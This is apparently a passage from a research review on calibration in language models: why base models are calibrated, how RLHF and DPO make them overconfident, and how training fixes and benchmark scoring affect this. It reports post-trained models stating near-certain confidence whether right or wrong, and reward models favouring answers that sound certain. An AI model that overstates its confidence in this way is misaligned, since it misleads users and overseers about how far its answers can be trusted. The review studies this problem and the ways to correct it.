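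GPT-4 adds little to the evidence on how size affects calibration, since OpenAI did not disclose how large it is. OpenAI also reported no BIG-bench results for it, because parts of the benchmark had accidentally got into its training data.

### Why training on rewards can break calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of why base models are calibrated and why post-training can undo this. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on a large group of questions but right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every wording of its top answer by 6/7, and the probability of everything else by 4/3, would lower its confidence to 60%.

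This correction also lowers the loss that the model was trained to minimize, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct text. The loss rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154, on the 60% of questions where the top answer is right. It falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288, on the other 40%. The average change is

0.6 × 0.154 − 0.4 × 0.288 ≈ −0.023

A well-trained base model should therefore have made the correction already. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such correction would lower its loss.

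The rest of the theory has only partial proofs. It assumes that training finds any correction that is easy for the model to learn, and that a correction is easy when the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to give each possible answer. It doesn't have to identify the right answer. To test this, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's answers to grade-school math problems. When the add-on learned to do this well, the model was also well calibrated.

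The theory may also explain why Guo and colleagues found such poor calibration in image classifiers. Developers of language models usually stop training before the loss on unseen text starts to rise, but developers of image classifiers care more about the number of mistakes and often keep training while the loss on unseen images rises.

Rewards for correct answers create a different incentive. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's evidence makes the first one 60% likely to be right. If the model gives the first answer with probability q, its average reward is

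0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is highest when q is 1, so the best strategy is always to give the first answer. The model therefore ends up assigning 100% probability to an answer that is right 60% of the time.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1 with two models trained from it. The first had gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the text of example answers. The second had gone through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training and DPO does not.

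The comparison covers only one family of models, and supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of miscalibration. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts calibration only on questions that resemble the training data.

The theory also predicts that step-by-step reasoning can make a model miscalibrated, because the model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it. Base models became miscalibrated when they solved math problems this way. Post-trained models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on grade-school problems but overconfident on a harder set made up mostly of competition-style problems.

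Reasoning may improve calibration on factual questions. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt of a post-trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They sampled 16 answers to each question and measured confidence as the share of answers that had the same meaning. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy by squaring them before averaging, fell from 0.271 to 0.212.

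### Post-training and the size trend

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested post-trained versions of their six base models on MMLU, first with the same plain prompt they gave the base models, then in the chat format, which marks the user and assistant turns.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained, plain prompt | ECE, post-trained, chat format | Accuracy, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 69.1% |
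| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 74.5% |

Average ECE rose from 0.062 for the base models to 0.193 after post-training and 0.220 in the chat format, so most of the loss of calibration came from post-training rather than the format. Meanwhile, average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 72.9%.

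The larger post-trained model has a lower ECE in all three families, a clearer size trend than among the base models. But most of the improvement comes from higher accuracy, as in Shen's test of stated confidence. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE of 1 minus its accuracy. In the chat format, the smaller and larger Llama models had ECEs of 54% and 53% of this value. The figures were 89% and 82% for Qwen, and 101% and 96% for Gemma, so both Gemma models were about as badly calibrated as if they had been 100% confident in every answer.

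This comparison assumes that the ECE figures cover only the models' top answers. The paper says they cover all four options, but if they did, a model with Gemma 3 4B's accuracy that was always certain would score only 0.209, about half of the reported 0.421. The paper's description is probably wrong, for the base models' figures as well.

Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern with semantic calibration. Among overconfident models, more accurate ones had lower calibration error mainly because they had less room to be overconfident.

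### Answers presented as the model's own

Post-trained models are also more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave each model a question and one of its answer options, placed in either the assistant's turn or the user's. They measured in three ways how confident the model was that the answer was correct. The table shows the average increase in confidence and ECE when the answer was in the assistant's turn rather than the user's.

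| Measure of confidence | Increase in confidence | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 17.9 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 26.1 points |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with increases in confidence of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had good reason to. That inference would be sensible if the model had chosen the answer itself, but in the MMLU test the researchers put all four options in the assistant's turn, including many that the model would not have picked. The bias also appeared on math problems and open-ended questions, so it isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

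The finding suggests a simple fix, which is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking how confident the model is. This reduces overconfidence without retraining, but does not remove it. A model's confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to an average of 198% to 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and 135% to 243% when they were in the user's.

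### Stated confidence after post-training

If post-training distorts a model's token probabilities, asking the model to state its confidence as a number might work better. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after the researchers adjusted the temperature. The result was similar for the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

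Matta and colleagues did not find this advantage in a newer model. They tested a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters on 1,500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Confidence | RMS calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.778 | 0.559 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.700 | 0.596 |
| Share of 16 answers with the same meaning | 0.251 | 0.825 |

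The stated probabilities were nearly always close to 100%, whether the answer was right or wrong. Agreement between samples was much more informative, although measuring it requires 16 answers to every question.

The reward model, which scores answers during RLHF, may be one cause of inflated stated confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of how good the answers are, so a model trained on those scores learns to sound certain.

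### When calibration error falls but confidence does not improve

RLHF does not always raise calibration error. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solved grade-school math problems step by step and stated its confidence. Its ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257 after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm.

The model's ECE fell because its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%, not because it became more cautious. If it was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 98.5% before the training and 99.6% afterwards. AUROC hardly changed, from 0.514 to 0.523, so the model's stated confidence remained almost useless for finding errors.

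Matta and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version that had gone through additional RLHF, and measured confidence by agreement between samples. RMS calibration error improved from 0.365 to 0.325, but AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is no better than chance. Both can happen if the model's confidence moves closer to its average accuracy but no longer varies with whether the answer is right.

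Matta and colleagues conclude that alignment training makes models confident at the expense of accurate uncertainty. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one pair of models and 200 questions, and some of the change could be due to chance. The starting model also seems to have been post-trained already, since its scores are identical to those the paper lists for an instruction-tuned Llama model. The comparison therefore probably measures the effect of more RLHF, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant.

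### Repairs during training

Developers can add a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) did this for a Llama model that was significantly overconfident after DPO. Further fine-tuning with a penalty based on ECE improved the model's calibration. The researchers argue that such a penalty becomes necessary once a model has been fine-tuned so heavily for performance that simpler fine-tuning can no longer keep it calibrated.

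Ordinary supervised fine-tuning may be enough to improve calibration in some cases. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. The researchers trained copies of it on the same data, each using supervised fine-tuning, more reinforcement learning, or DPO. For math and trivia questions, the model learned from its own correct solutions, which helped preserve its performance.

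The copy trained with supervised fine-tuning reached an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879 over seven tests. More reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without correcting the confidence. These results agree with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory. But the training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so fine-tuning may improve calibration less on unfamiliar questions.

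Reinforcement learning can also improve calibration if the reward depends on the stated confidence. For example, if the reward for each answer is 1 minus the Brier score of the stated confidence, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is right. A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average reward of 0.76 if it always states 60% confidence, but only 0.60 if it always states 100%.

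*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested PPO with calibrated rewards. When the Llama 3 model answered CommonsenseQA questions without step-by-step reasoning, one version cut ECE to 0.046, compared with 0.173 for ordinary PPO. Accuracy was about the same (77.0% versus 76.4%), as was AUROC (0.584 versus 0.582), so the model had become less overconfident but hardly better at recognizing its mistakes.

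*CALIBER* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to calibrate a model's confidence both before and after it reasons. The researchers compared it with methods that train only one of the two. *CALIBER* had the lowest ECE on all four benchmarks with a 7-billion-parameter model, and on three of the four with a 30-billion-parameter model. No competing method beat it on both ECE and AUROC. The researchers warn that a method can improve one of these measures while making the other worse.

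### What benchmarks reward

Developers have little incentive to use such repairs if they compete mainly on accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 20% chance of being right therefore gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know." Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, is an exception because it reports calibration error as a central result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense expect standard training to keep damaging calibration until evaluators treat it as a main criterion alongside accuracy.
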